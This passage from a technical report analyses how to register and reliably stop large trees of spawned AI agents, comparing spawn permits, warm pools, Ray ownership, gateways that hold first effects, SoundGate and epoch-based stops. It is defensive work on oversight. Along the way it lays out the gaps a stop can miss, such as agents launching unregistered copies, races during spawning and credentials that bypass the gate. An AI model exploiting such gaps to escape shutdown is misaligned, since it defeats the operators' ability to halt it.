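The control plane writes the permit when agent 23 first asks to spawn, and waits for the write to commit. After that, a supervisor program on host 8 can start children without contacting the registry. The supervisor counts the children and refuses to start an eleventh, or any child after 12:00:05. This enforces the maximum only if agent 23 cannot change the count or bypass the supervisor.

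In the example, 1,111 agents have children, including the root, so the tree needs 1,111 permits instead of 11,110 separate records. Permits reduce the number of writes but not the latency, because each level still waits for one write. Four levels add 40 milliseconds, the same as when parents register their children in parallel. The saving disappears if the control plane gives every agent a permit in case it spawns, because the 10,000 agents on the bottom level would then get permits they never use.

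Batching siblings takes the same number of writes as using permits and keeps every agent's name, so permits have no advantage when parents start all their children at once. Permits are more useful when a parent starts children gradually, for example by replacing each one that finishes, because those requests never arrive together and so can't be batched. They also help during registry outages. A parent with a five-minute permit can keep spawning through a four-minute outage, up to its limit of ten.

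A permit could cover several generations:

| One permit covers | Permits for the tree | Agents behind each permit |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,111 | 10 |
| Children and grandchildren | 101 | 110 |
| All four levels | 1 | 11,110 |

The last row barely counts as a registry because it shows only that a job exists and how large it may become. Someone who wants to stop one branch has to get the details elsewhere.

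A permit for ten children shows only how many may exist and where. If agent 23 started three, the list still allows for seven that don't exist. To stop the group, an operator has to cancel the unused starts and tell host 8 to end everything under P-0417. A company that must confirm the stop can't check off each child by name, so it needs a reply from host 8. If host 8 doesn't reply, someone may have to switch the machine off.

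Ray's way of naming tasks could recover some of the missing detail. According to Wang and colleagues (2021), Ray computes a task's identifier from its parent's identifier and the number of tasks the parent has started so far. If agents were named the same way, a stopper who knew the parent's identifier and the limit could compute all ten possible identifiers and block each one's access to tools, but still wouldn't know which of the ten were running.

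The expiry time only limits when children can start. A child that starts just before 12:00:05 runs until about 12:01:05. If the registry deletes the permit when it expires, up to ten running agents disappear from the list for a minute. The registry should instead keep the permit until host 8 confirms that all the children have ended. If host 8's clock is two seconds slow, its supervisor accepts starts for two seconds after the permit expires by the registry's clock.

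A supervisor that crashes can lose its count of the children it has started. Suppose the supervisor on host 8 has started six children when it fails, and the children survive. If it restarts with the count at zero, it can start ten more, for a total of 16 under a permit for ten. The safest rule is to treat the old permit as fully used after a restart and request a new one. Otherwise, the supervisor has to save the count to disk before each start, which is much faster than a quorum write but still blocks. Only one supervisor may use a given permit, because two supervisors keeping separate counts could also exceed the limit.

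Ray's scheduling offers a partial precedent. A Ray process with a task to run leases a worker process, and it can then send more tasks to that worker without going back to the scheduler. It returns the lease after a set time or when it runs out of suitable tasks. Wang and colleagues found that reusing leases reduced the load on the scheduler. However, a worker runs one task at a time, so a lease limits how many tasks run at once but not how many start in total.

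### Environments registered in advance

An agent's environment can have a record long before the agent has a task. GKE Agent Sandbox, a Google Cloud product based on an open-source Kubernetes project, prepares isolated environments this way by keeping a *warm pool* of pods that have already booted. Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that the pool can allocate 300 sandboxes per second per cluster, with 90% of allocations complete within 200 milliseconds.

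Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* defines the main parts, and Kubernetes' usual order of operations suggests how they fit together:

1. An operator sets up a pool, and Kubernetes records each pod before any machine starts it.
2. The pods boot and wait.
3. A program that needs a sandbox creates a `SandboxClaim`, which is itself a Kubernetes record.
4. A controller sees the claim and assigns a ready pod to it.
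5. The program uses the sandbox.

Two writes therefore happen before the sandbox is in use. The pod's record may be hours old by then, and the claim's record must exist before the controller can act on the claim. It is unclear from Google's two announcements whether the controller also records which pod it assigned before the program can use the sandbox. If that write comes later, a stopper could briefly see the pod and the claim without a record linking them.

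The warm pool saves boot time, but it doesn't reduce the number of writes. The invented tree would need 11,110 pod records before the burst and 11,110 claims during it. At 300 allocations a second, one cluster would take 37 seconds to fill those claims, so an operator would need four clusters to keep up with the burst. One allocation in ten takes longer than 200 milliseconds. If slow allocations are independent, about 65% of parents with ten children would have at least one child that waits that long. The allocation rate and latency are Google's own figures, and Royal and Hockin don't describe the test behind them.

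An operator could reduce the load during the burst by letting programs take environments first and recording the claims afterwards. Every running agent would still be in a listed environment, but the list wouldn't yet show which environments were in use or by which job, so stopping one job might require shutting down the whole pool. A separate pool for each job would avoid this but leave more capacity idle. Google limits the cost of idle capacity by keeping some virtual machines suspended and using them to refill the warm pool.

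A crash between the claim and the agent's start leaves a claimed environment with no agent in it. Agent Sandbox lets users set an absolute time at which it deletes the sandbox, which cleans up these environments and limits how long an untracked agent can run.

A list of sandboxes may not be a list of agents, though. Google describes giving each tool call its own sandbox, so the agent itself may run elsewhere. Ending the sandbox then ends only that tool call, and the agent can request another sandbox. With one sandbox per tool call, the full tree would request 11,110 sandboxes a second, 37 times the rate Google reports for one cluster.

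### Ray's central store and the lineage stash

Ray's developers began with a central store and moved away from it in stages. *Ray* (2017) describes a distributed, fault-tolerant store for the system's control state and reports more than 1.8 million tasks a second. According to Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper, this version of Ray had to write to the store before running each task. If that also applied to the speed test, Ray was registering tasks synchronously at about 1,600 times the example's start rate. Ray could split the store into *shards*, each holding some of the records, so that no single database had to handle every write.

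The delay was still a problem for tasks that lasted only a few milliseconds. Wang, Liagouris and colleagues (2019), in *Lineage Stash*, moved the write off the path that a task has to wait for. A task's *lineage* is the chain of earlier tasks that it depends on, which Ray uses to repeat lost work after a failure. The new design works like this:

1. The parent's machine puts the new task's record in a local, in-memory stash and begins sending it to the central store.
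2. Without waiting for the store, it sends the task to the machine that will run it. If the order of tasks could affect the result, it also sends any earlier records that the store hasn't yet confirmed.
3. The receiving machine adds the records to its own stash and runs the task.
4. Each machine removes a record from its stash once the store has confirmed it and everything it depends on.

The researchers tested this with 64 processes in a ring, each passing empty tasks to the next. The median task took 0.96 milliseconds when Ray wrote the record first and 0.48 milliseconds with the stash. When they added 5 milliseconds to each write to simulate a slower store, some write-first tasks took more than 6 milliseconds, while the median with the stash stayed at 0.48.

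The gap was wider when Ray also had to record the order in which tasks ran. With the slower store, the write-first median rose to 11.07 milliseconds, compared with 0.70 milliseconds for a stash that forwarded each unconfirmed record up to eight times. Without a limit on forwarding, the stash's median was 4 milliseconds because the machines sent so many old records with each new task.

The central store in these tests had no replicas, so the write-first times don't include a quorum write. The throughput result is more relevant to agents, which can easily tolerate a few milliseconds of delay. In a test that counted words in a stream of text, the stash version could keep up with 400,000 records a second on 32 machines, but the write-first version couldn't because the store was a bottleneck.

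For someone who has to stop agents, the lineage stash is asynchronous registration with extra copies. A running task's only records may be in the memory of a few machines, and they are lost if those machines fail before the store receives a copy. Wang and colleagues (2019) accept this because no surviving machine will have received the task's result, so Ray can behave as if the task never ran. That reasoning doesn't work for an agent that has already emailed a customer. In the paper, a task that sends output to the outside world first waits for the store to confirm its record and any unconfirmed records it depends on.

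The recovery procedure could also help a stopper. When a process fails, the other processes write everything in their stashes to the central store and reply once the store has confirmed it. A stopper could ask every machine to do the same and then read the list. This would add a few milliseconds to each stop order instead of to every start. It works only if every machine replies, and agents that start after their machine has replied can still be missing from the list.

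### Ownership

In Ray 0.7, machines wrote records to the central store asynchronously and kept a lease on each task, so that other machines could detect a failure when the lease expired. This removed the delay, but machines still had to coordinate to detect failures and decide which of them should repeat lost work. *Ownership*, which Ray adopted in version 1.0, divides the records among the processes that create tasks. The process that called a task also detects its failure and decides which machine should repeat the lost work.

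The caller, or *owner*, starts a task as follows:

1. It asks a scheduler for a worker.
2. The scheduler grants one or names another machine to try.
3. The owner writes the task's next location in a table in its own memory.
4. It sends the task to the worker, or repeats the request at the other machine.

The record is therefore always written before the task starts, without a network trip. In tests by Wang and colleagues (2021), tasks started with 1.6 times lower latency on average than under either the leases or a central master. The central design, with its store split into two shards, scaled steadily to about 60 machines and then fell behind. In an image-classification service, ownership and the central design both had a median latency of 54 milliseconds, but the slowest requests took 108 milliseconds with ownership and about 1 second with the central design.

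The centralized design in this comparison was a modified version of Ray 0.7, and another centralized registry might do better. Its store again had no replicas, so results might be worse with a replicated store that waits for a quorum.

With full ownership, the invented tree would need only one central record, for the root. A stopper would query the root for its children, then query them for theirs, until all 1,111 parents had responded. If each response took 10 milliseconds and the stopper queried all the parents at each level in parallel, this would take 40 milliseconds.

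The weakness is that if a parent doesn't respond, the stopper can't find any of its descendants. If one of the root's ten children doesn't respond, for example, the stopper misses that child's 1,110 descendants. If each of the 1,111 parents independently has a 0.1% chance of not responding, the list omits 43 agents on average. About a quarter of that average comes from the rare case in which the root doesn't respond and the stopper finds no descendants.

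If all 1,111 parents are recorded centrally, a parent that doesn't respond can hide at most ten bottom-level agents. This takes 1,111 writes, the same number as using permits or batches of siblings. However, if the machines that hold the parents' tables fail, only the 1,111 central records survive.

The software around the parent, rather than the parent's model, should keep the table. In Ray, the owner is a worker process that follows fixed rules. A language model that kept its own list of children could forget one, or leave one out after reading a malicious instruction.

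### When an owner dies

An owner's table is in the memory of one process, so it disappears if that process fails. It therefore doesn't count as committed if the children can outlive their owner. The 2021 design deals with this by ending the children too, which Wang and colleagues call *fate sharing*:

1. The machine's scheduler announces that the owner has failed. If the whole machine has failed, other machines notice that its heartbeats have stopped.
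2. Schedulers take back the workers that were running the owner's tasks.
3. Other processes that depend on the owner's results end as well.
4. The process that owned the failed owner's task runs that task again, which creates new children.

Fate sharing makes agents easier to stop, because ending a parent also ends its descendants. Step 4 can make stopping them harder. If an operator stops an agent partway down the tree, its parent may treat this as a failure and restart the branch. To prevent this, the operator has to stop the tree from the top or tell the parent that the stop was deliberate.

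Repeating the work can cause damage too. Ray's recovery assumes that running a task twice has the same effect as running it once, so an agent that has already paid an invoice could pay it again. A language model may also choose different actions the second time. Operators should turn off automatic restarts for agents that act on the outside world.

Children keep running for some time after their owner ends. In one of the paper's failure tests, machines declared another machine dead after 1 second without a heartbeat. Each child in the invented example would make about one more tool call in that second. If a partition cuts off the children's machine, the announcement may not arrive at all, and the children keep running. To cover that case, a child could end itself after failing to reach its parent for a few seconds.

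Ray's documentation describes more limited recovery than the 2021 paper does. According to *Object Fault Tolerance*, Ray can recover lost data but can't recover from an owner's failure, and a program that still needs the owner's data receives an `OwnerDiedError`. Wang and colleagues had already noted that few users relied on automatic recovery. Children may still be running when the program receives the error, so an operator who copies this design should kill a parent in a test and check the machines for surviving children.

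Some Ray releases have also registered long-lived actors synchronously with a central service while leaving short tasks to their owners. In the 2021 paper, callers own actors as well. Because Ray's design has changed, an operator who wants this arrangement would need to check the release in use. The same division makes sense for agents. Giving an agent its own central record adds little overhead if the agent will run for hours, while a parent can track helpers that last a second.

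### Agent Substrate

Google introduced Agent Substrate, another open-source project, in May 2026. Royal and Hockin write that it is for "millions of sub-second tool calls" that would overwhelm a standard Kubernetes control plane. According to its README (Agent Substrate, 2026), the project uses Kubernetes to supply machines, but agents don't have to wait for the Kubernetes control plane.

Agent Substrate calls each agent or other program an *actor*. Unlike a pod, an actor doesn't need a machine of its own all the time. The system saves an idle actor's memory and files, frees its *worker* (a pod that is ready to run actors), and restores the actor on any suitable worker when a request arrives. In one demonstration, about 250 actors shared eight pods. Someone trying to stop an agent from the Kubernetes list would see the eight pods but not which actors were on each.

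The records of actors are in a separate database. Fajobi (2026), in *Making Running Optional*, summarises the project's architecture:

| Record | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Templates for actors, and the size of each worker pool | Kubernetes |
| Each actor's state and current worker | Redis or Valkey, two closely related databases, by default |
| An idle actor's saved memory and files | The machine's own disk or object storage |

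An actor's record is created before the actor first runs. kagent's *Code Share* shows that a new actor starts in the state `SUSPENDED`, without a worker. When a request arrives, the actor moves to `RESUMING` and then to `RUNNING`. According to Fajobi, the control plane locks the actor's record, picks an idle worker, has the actor restored there, and marks it as running only once the worker is ready. Any process that stops actors therefore has to treat those in `RESUMING` as alive too.

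An actor's record and its worker's record may be on different parts of the database, so the control plane can't update both at once. Instead, it uses locks, version checks and steps that it can safely repeat. A crash between the two updates can leave the records inconsistent until a later attempt completes the work, so a stopper should check both.

It is unclear from these accounts whether an actor's record has committed in the strict sense before the actor runs. Redis normally confirms a write before its replicas have a copy, so an operator would have to check how the database is set up. It is also unclear whether each of the "millions" of tool calls gets its own actor or runs inside an existing one. As with containers, helper agents that run as loops inside an actor would share its record.

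A suspended actor wakes up at the next request. In the sequence that kagent shows, an operator must suspend an actor before deleting it, so a request could arrive between the two commands and wake it.

Fajobi lists design targets of 1,000 wake-ups a second, slightly below the invented tree's start rate, and activation within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases. A later version of the README for Agent Substrate still describes the project as not ready for production. The project is an example of how Google's engineers separate frequent changes from configuration that rarely changes, but it is not yet evidence that the separation works at the scale they want.

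### Which design to try first

An operator whose registry can't keep up with one write per agent should probably try batching first, since it cuts writes by about 90% and still lists every agent. Permits suit parents that spawn gradually, and ownership suits short-lived helpers that end reliably with their parent. A warm pool helps when boot time is the problem, whichever method records the agents.

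For the invented tree of 11,110 agents, with the lineage stash included for comparison, the designs work out as follows:

| Design | Central writes | Added wait over four levels | What a crash can leave | What the central list shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One write per agent, in parallel | 11,110 | 40 ms | A record without an agent | Every agent |
| Batching by time | About 1,000 | 60 ms | A batch of records without agents | Every agent |
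| Batching by siblings | 1,111 | 40 ms | Up to ten records without agents | Every agent |
| Spawn permits | 1,111 | 40 ms | A permit with an unknown number of children | A maximum and a machine for each parent |
| Warm pool | 11,110 in advance and 11,110 claims | Up to 200 ms per level for 90% of allocations | A claimed environment without an agent | Every environment, and its job once the claim arrives |
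| Ownership, with only the root recorded centrally | 1 | Local writes only | Children that run on if fate sharing fails | The root |
| Lineage stash | 11,110, after the starts | None for the central write | Running agents without records | Agents whose records have arrived |
| Agent Substrate | At least one per actor, plus changes of state | Target of 100 ms per activation | Actor and worker records that disagree | Every actor, but not agents inside it |

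## Letting an agent boot before its record commits, but not act

The control plane can boot an agent's environment while the agent's record commits. Booting often takes longer than committing, so this can hide the wait, though it doesn't reduce the number of registry writes the way batching and permits do. The control plane only has to make sure the agent can't change anything outside its sandbox until its record has committed. The first such change is the agent's *first effect*.

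The design works like this:

1. A parent asks for a child. The control plane chooses an identifier, sends the child's record to the registry and, at the same moment, tells a machine to boot the child's environment.
2. The environment boots without credentials. Its only network connection leads to a *gateway*, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests to the model and to tools.
3. The model receives its task through the gateway, reasons about it and asks for a tool. If the record hasn't committed yet, the gateway holds that request.
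4. The record commits, and the control plane tells the gateway to open for that identifier.
5. The gateway adds the credentials, forwards the request and returns the result to the agent.

If the write fails or takes too long, the control plane shuts down the environment and discards the model's output. If the control plane crashes, the environment may keep running without a record, but it can't act, and a timer on its machine can shut it down.

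Every agent that can *act* has a committed record, but an agent may start reasoning before it has one. The write-then-start guarantee that every running agent is in the set of committed records (A ⊆ R) therefore no longer holds.

### The delay that remains

If the agent waits for its record once it has booted, the added delay is

max(0, write time − boot time).

Suppose the environment boots in 200 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond write then adds nothing, and a 500-millisecond write adds 300 milliseconds.

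If the agent may also reason while it waits, the model's first response hides even more of the write. With a response time of 2 seconds, a 500-millisecond write looks like this:

```
    0 ms   control plane sends the record and begins the boot
  200 ms   environment is ready and the model receives its task
  500 ms   record commits and the gateway opens
2,200 ms   model asks for its first tool, and the gateway forwards the request
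```

Two seconds is not unusually long. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports an average of 3.75 seconds per step for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even a one-second stall while etcd elects a new leader would add no noticeable delay if it overlapped with a response that long.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts the time to issue short-lived credentials at tens of milliseconds. If the control plane requests them only after the record commits, that delay is added to the write time. The control plane can instead request them while the agent boots and leave them with the gateway, where the agent can't read them.

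Overlapping the boot with the commit doesn't help much when the registry lacks capacity. In the earlier example of a registry that commits 500 writes a second, the last agent's record takes about 12 seconds to commit. The agent spends 2.2 seconds of that booting and producing its first response, then waits about 10 more before it can act. Only about the first 18% of agents would avoid a delay.

Doing work early also saves time only if the agent would have been waiting anyway. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, tested a system that approves an exact action in advance, then makes a short final check when the agent is ready to act. The test covered 4,800 uploads to Microsoft's cloud, with 1, 8 or 32 running at a time. At 32, the final step took under 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases, compared with 334 milliseconds when the approval happened at the last moment. But the whole process took longer on average,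 about 2 seconds instead of half a second, because approved actions waited for the rest of their batch. A registry record is easier to prepare early than such an approval, because the control plane can determine its contents as soon as a parent requests a child, while an exact action can't be approved until the model has chosen it.

### Before the boot, the first model call or the first effect

An operator can make an agent wait for its record at any of three points. Waiting before the boot or before the first model call counts as synchronous registration, but waiting before the first effect doesn't, since the model is already working by then. For a 200-millisecond boot and a 2-second response, the choices compare as follows:

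| Where the agent waits | What it can do without a record | Added delay, 10 ms write | Added delay, 500 ms write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boot | Nothing | 10 ms | 500 ms |
| Before the first model call | Load its software | 0 | 300 ms |
| Before the first effect | Reason, and read what is in its sandbox | 0 | 0 |

An environment paused before its first model call uses some memory and processor time, but no model is choosing actions in it. It can still do harm if its setup scripts download packages from the internet, because a malicious package could run code before the environment is registered. The network restrictions therefore have to apply from the start of boot.

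An agent that waits before its first effect also spends money on inference, usually for one response, because the model can't continue after a tool call until it gets the result. The cost is higher if the operator lets unrecorded agents use tools inside the sandbox, for example to run code or edit files. Such an agent could keep working and calling the model for as long as the registry was down.

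The agent can also read any data that its parent put in the sandbox. This data stays with the operator if the operator runs the model on its own machines, but if another company runs the model, every prompt may send some of the data to that company. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) counts sending protected data to a model as an effect in itself when nobody can undo the disclosure. An operator with such data can keep it out of the sandbox until the record commits, or make the agent wait for the commit before its first model call.

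For most operators, the best place to block is probably the first model call. With a fast registry this adds no delay, and no model ever works without a record. Blocking only at the first effect is mainly useful when writes are slow, such as when replicas are on different continents, or when agents have no boot time to overlap with the write because they are loops in a running program or come from a warm pool. Even then, saving 10 milliseconds before a 2-second response is hardly worth the weaker guarantee.

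A gateway that refuses unrecorded agents also helps contain unregistered copies, wherever agents wait for their records. An agent with a shell might launch a second copy of itself without going through the control plane. The copy has no record, but it runs inside its parent's sandbox and can reach the outside world only through the parent's gateway connection. If an operator closes that connection, both lose access.

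### Why spawning counts as an effect

Letting an unrecorded agent start children can cause problems even if the children can't act either. Suppose the registry fails just after the root's record commits, and the gateway blocks payments and messages but not spawning. The root's ten children boot, reason and ask for children of their own, and so do their children. All 11,110 descendants can be running without records. Each has used at least one model response, and when the registry recovers, they may all begin to act within a few seconds.

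If spawning counts as an effect, the root's ten children can boot, but none can spawn until its own record has committed, so the tree stops at ten unrecorded agents.

An unrecorded agent could also act through its children. Records don't always commit in the order the control plane sends them, so a child's record may commit before its parent's. The gateway would then let the child act on instructions from an unrecorded parent. An unrecorded agent could also message a recorded one and ask it to send an email, so the gateway has to hold messages between agents as well.

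This rule limits unrecorded growth to one generation, but a generation can be large. If the registry fails after the first three levels have records, the 1,000 agents on the third level can still request 10,000 children, all of which boot and wait. The control plane should also limit the number of unconfirmed records. With a limit of 500, it would boot 500 of the children and make the other requests wait.

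If child agents are loops inside the same process, the program that runs them has to enforce the rule. It can create a child without sending anything over the network, so a gateway that handles only network traffic wouldn't detect the child until it called the model.

### A current check before any effect

Recent work on permissions makes the same separation between thinking and acting. Salas addresses agents that act on outdated information, such as a policy that someone changed while the agent was working. He lets agents compute from old information but requires a central service, the *authority*, to approve each effect against the current state.

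An agent submits a proposed action with a list of the policies, facts, models and tools it relied on. The authority compares their versions with the current ones. If any relevant version has changed, it rejects the proposal, and the agent starts again from up-to-date information. Otherwise, it checks the proposal itself. If the proposal passes, the authority records its approval and a command to carry out the action in a single transaction, and a separate program sends the command. If the authority is unreachable, agents can keep computing, but their proposed actions can't take effect until it is reachable again.

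An operator could apply this to registration by having the authority also check that the agent's own record has committed. The agent might waste some computation, but it couldn't act without a committed record.

Salas built the main parts of the design as prototypes. One ran invented workflows for approving a new supplier, three times with Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. When a tax rule changed partway through, the prototype repeated the tax check and kept the results that didn't depend on it. Another prototype used a single machine to run the authority, the sending program and a service that received the effects. The authority issued 18 commands, and 18 effects followed, despite lost replies and a restart.

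In a variation on this test, some effects used credentials that bypassed the authority. Eight extra effects occurred, and none appeared in the authority's own records. Comparing those records with the receiving service's log revealed all eight within 61 to 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened. A run registry has the same weakness, since it can't block an agent that holds a working password for the target system.

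Salas says the tests did not measure throughput, the slowest response times, operation over long distances, recovery when a production server fails, or authentication with real production identities. The tests support the logic of the design but do not show whether it could keep up with 1,111 new agents a second.

### SoundGate

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, does report performance figures, for a gate called SoundGate. It is a small program that runs outside the software that manages the agents, and every tool that changes something must ask it for permission first. A request names the run that the action belongs to, a key that identifies the action, and whether a person must approve it. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

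1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

None of the rules checks whether a registry lists the agent. To make SoundGate enforce registration, an operator would have to add a rule, ahead of the others, that holds any action from an agent without a committed record.

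SoundGate works only if every effect passes through it. The basic method wraps each tool in about 22 lines of code, but any tool a developer forgets to wrap is uncontrolled. Khan therefore also tested network restrictions in the operating system that let a tool's process reach only the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Writing to shared files or memory can have effects without using the network, so those writes need separate restrictions. If the gate is down, tools must not act.

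According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but has access to less information about the task. A registration check needs only the agent's identity, so an operator can put it close to the resource without losing much.

The figure of about 1 millisecond per write comes from a test on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop. An agent running on GPT-4o made 20 writes over 20 conversations, and the gate released them all, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. The conversations typically took 37 seconds each. The test was small, and approval was automatic and immediate. The gate's records were probably kept only in memory, because a single client waited much longer when SoundGate flushed each record to disk.

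A separate test on one workstation measured that durable mode, in which SoundGate replies only after the flush:

| Clients sending requests at once | Admissions per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 9.7 ms |
| 8 | 715 | 10.5 ms |
| 32 | 2,397 | 10.8 ms |
| 128 | 11,984 | 6.9 ms |

The rate of about 12,000 a second depends on batching. With 128 clients, each flush covered about 116 admissions on average. So an operator can't expect 12,000 durable admissions a second at 1 millisecond each.

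A flush on one machine also doesn't count as a commit if the record must survive the loss of that machine. Khan also tested three replicas, all on one computer, which handled 1,000 to 1,900 admissions a second with up to 32 clients. With an artificial network delay of about 10 milliseconds per round trip, one client completed 26 admissions a second, at a median of 21.5 milliseconds each, and eight clients together completed 146 a second. The delay also applied between the client and the gate, so these results overstate how much replication alone slows admission.

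### Sixty checks per agent

The main objection to checking each effect is that it replaces one write per agent with one check per action. In the example, each agent makes 60 tool calls, so the tree would need 666,600 checks instead of 11,110 writes. The peak load would rise from 1,111 writes a second during the burst to 11,110 checks a second while the whole tree is running. That is about 93% of the rate SoundGate handled in its fastest durable test. Delays grow quickly as a registry nears its capacity, so one gate would not be enough.

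The load would be lower if many of the calls only read data, because SoundGate doesn't check reads. An operator can also divide the work among several gates, since SoundGate shares no state between runs. But if the whole tree counts as one run, all its effects go to the same gate. If each agent is its own run, cancelling the tree means cancelling 11,111 runs, including the root's, across all the gates.

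How much the checks slow down an agent depends on the service. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for an authorisation service in the cloud, not counting the network trip to reach it, and 174 milliseconds for a local version that had to launch a Python program. If all 60 calls in the example need a check and the agent waits for each, the cost is:

| Type of check | Time per check | Total for 60 checks | Compared with 60 seconds of work |
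|---|---|---|---|
| SoundGate in the shop test | 1.1 ms | 0.07 s | 0.1% |
| SoundGate, durable, 128 clients | 6.9 ms | 0.4 s | 0.7% |
| Cloud service | 53 ms | 3.2 s | 5% |
| Local Python program | 174 ms | 10.4 s | 17% |

Registration alone doesn't need these repeated checks. Once an agent's record has committed, it stays committed until the agent ends, so the gateway can check once at the first effect and store the result. SoundGate writes to disk for every effect because it also prevents the same action from happening twice, which an operator may want but registration doesn't require.

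An agent's permission to continue can change. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that a check made only at the beginning of a workflow can allow access to data that someone has since restricted. Even a check just before an action can be too early if permission changes in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) and *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) therefore require the check and the protected change to form one atomic step, so nothing can happen between them.

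A compromise that needs fewer checks is to check once at the first effect and then give the agent a short lease. With a 10-second lease, the gateway checks each agent six times in its minute of work instead of 60, and the full tree needs about 1,111 checks a second. However, an agent that loses its permission just after a check can make up to ten more calls, and the tree as a whole can make 111,100. A 2-second lease reduces this to two calls per agent but requires 30 checks per agent. At one call a second, the number of checks per agent multiplied by the maximum number of late calls is always 60, so halving the late calls doubles the checks.

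Faster agents can do more within the same lease. In a simulation in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), an agent making 100 calls per time step under a 60-step lease made 6,000 calls after losing its permission. When the permission covered 50 calls, however long they took, the agent made only 50, and the extra checks added about 2% to the number of operations. But in a simulation of slower agents in a bank, a limit of 60 calls did no better than a lease. An agent that rarely acts can keep an old permission for a long time before using it up, so the operator should make the permission expire after a set time or number of calls, whichever comes first.

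Leases also depend on accurate clocks. In one of Salas's tests, gateways could approve effects locally for a limited time. A gateway whose clock was wrong by more than the design allowed released an effect about 26 milliseconds too early. An operator can require a fresh check for every payment or other irreversible action and let the lease cover everything else.

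## Making a stop order reach agents that are still starting

Synchronous registration can give a stopper a complete list, but only for the moment of the read. Suppose an operator decides to stop the invented tree 4 seconds into its burst. The stopper reads an up-to-date list of 4,444 agents and takes 3 seconds to end them. In that time another 3,333 agents start, at 1,111 per second. Each has a committed record, but none is on the stopper's list. The stopper can correctly report that it ended every agent on its list while those 3,333 are still running.

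### When repeated sweeps catch up

The stopper can read the list again and end the new agents too. At the same pace, about 1,481 agents a second, the sweeps go like this:

| Sweep | Begins at | Agents on the list | Time to end them | Agents that start meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 s | 4,444 | 3.0 s | 3,333 |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 3,333 | 2.3 s | 2,500 |
| 3 | 9.3 s | 2,500 | 1.7 s | 833 |
| 4 | 10.9 s | 833 | 0.6 s | 0 |

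The last sweep ends at 11.5 seconds. By then the whole tree has started, and the stopper has had to end all 11,110 agents. (The table assumes that ending agents doesn't slow the spawning, which would be true if a script outside the tree requested them all.)

If the spawning went on indefinitely, each list would be three quarters as long as the one before, because the ratio between them is

starts per second / stops per second = 1,111 / 1,481 = 0.75.

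At 2,000 starts a second, each list would instead be 35% longer than the last, and the stopper would never catch up. Even a ratio below 1 doesn't bring the list to zero if each sweep has a fixed delay. If reading the list takes 0.1 seconds, the sweeps level off at about 444 agents each for as long as the spawning lasts.

Agents that spawn their own children can grow exponentially, so the comparison is then between the length of a sweep and the time in which the tree doubles. Suppose the tree doubles every D seconds and a sweep ends all the listed agents after T seconds. For each agent on the list, the sweep leaves

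2^(T/D) − 1

agents that weren't on it. With a doubling time of 2 seconds, a 3-second sweep leaves 1.8 new agents for every one it ends. A 1-second sweep leaves 0.41, and a group of 1,000 falls below one agent, on average, after eight sweeps. Sweeps shrink the tree only if each takes less time than the tree needs to double.

The stopper can also miss an agent after reaching an empty list. A child's record may still be on its way to the registry when the stopper reads the list, and the child then starts just after the stopper has declared the job done.

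### Raising the epoch before reading the list

The stopper can end this race by blocking new starts before it reads the list. To make that possible, the registry stores an *epoch* for each tree, a number attached to permission to spawn. Each agent's record carries the epoch under which it started. If the tree is at epoch 7, a stop goes as follows:

1. The stopper raises the tree's epoch to 8 and waits for that write to commit.
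2. From then on, the registry refuses to commit any new record that carries epoch 7.
3. The stopper waits until every start that had already committed under epoch 7 has finished or failed.
4. The stopper reads an up-to-date list and ends every agent on it.

In step 2, the registry must compare the epochs and write the record in one atomic operation, which databases such as etcd support with conditional writes. If the control plane reads the epoch first and writes the record afterwards, the stopper can raise the epoch in between, and the child starts despite the stop order. With an atomic operation, either the child's record is committed before the epoch is raised, so the list in step 4 includes it, or the registry refuses it.

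Step 3 covers agents that have a record but haven't yet received their task. If a stop order reaches the machine before the agent starts, there is nothing to end, and the agent starts a moment later. With a 200-millisecond boot after the record commits, about 222 agents in the example are in this state at any time. Each control plane should therefore report to the stopper when it has no starts left under epoch 7. If a control plane doesn't reply, the stopper can't call the stop complete.

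The control plane must copy a child's epoch from its parent's record. If it looked up the tree's current epoch instead, a parent left over from epoch 7 could ask for a child and get one stamped with epoch 8.

In the example, the epoch raise commits at 4.01 seconds, after 4,455 records. The boots in progress take up to another 0.2 seconds, the read takes 0.1, and ending the agents takes 3. The stop therefore finishes about 7.3 seconds into the burst instead of 11.5, and 6,655 agents never start. The raised epoch also prevents surviving parents from replacing children that the stopper has ended.

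An epoch number works better than a "stopped" flag. To run the job again, an operator would have to clear the flag, and a delayed request from the old tree could then succeed. With epochs, the new run starts at epoch 8 and the old request still fails.

Some of the designs that avoid a blocking write need extra steps:

- The holder of a spawn permit can start children without contacting the registry. The stopper has to deliver the new epoch to each holder or wait for the permits to expire, and then wait for the starts already in progress.
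- Under asynchronous registration, raising the number in the registry blocks nothing by itself. The stopper has to deliver it to every component that starts agents, then wait out the unrecorded window before listing. If a record with the old epoch arrives late, the registry should accept it and mark the agent for stopping, because refusing the record would hide an agent that is already running.
- If a tree spans several regional registries, the stopper has to raise the epoch in all of them before it lists agents in any. Otherwise a parent in one region can still get a child in another.
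- A control plane that fails open will start agents without checking the epoch while the registry is unreachable.

### Forks and kill signals on one Linux machine

Linux has to solve the same problem for processes. A process creates another by calling `fork`, which copies the calling process. If a program lists the processes in a group and then sends each one a kill signal, it can miss a child forked after it made the list.

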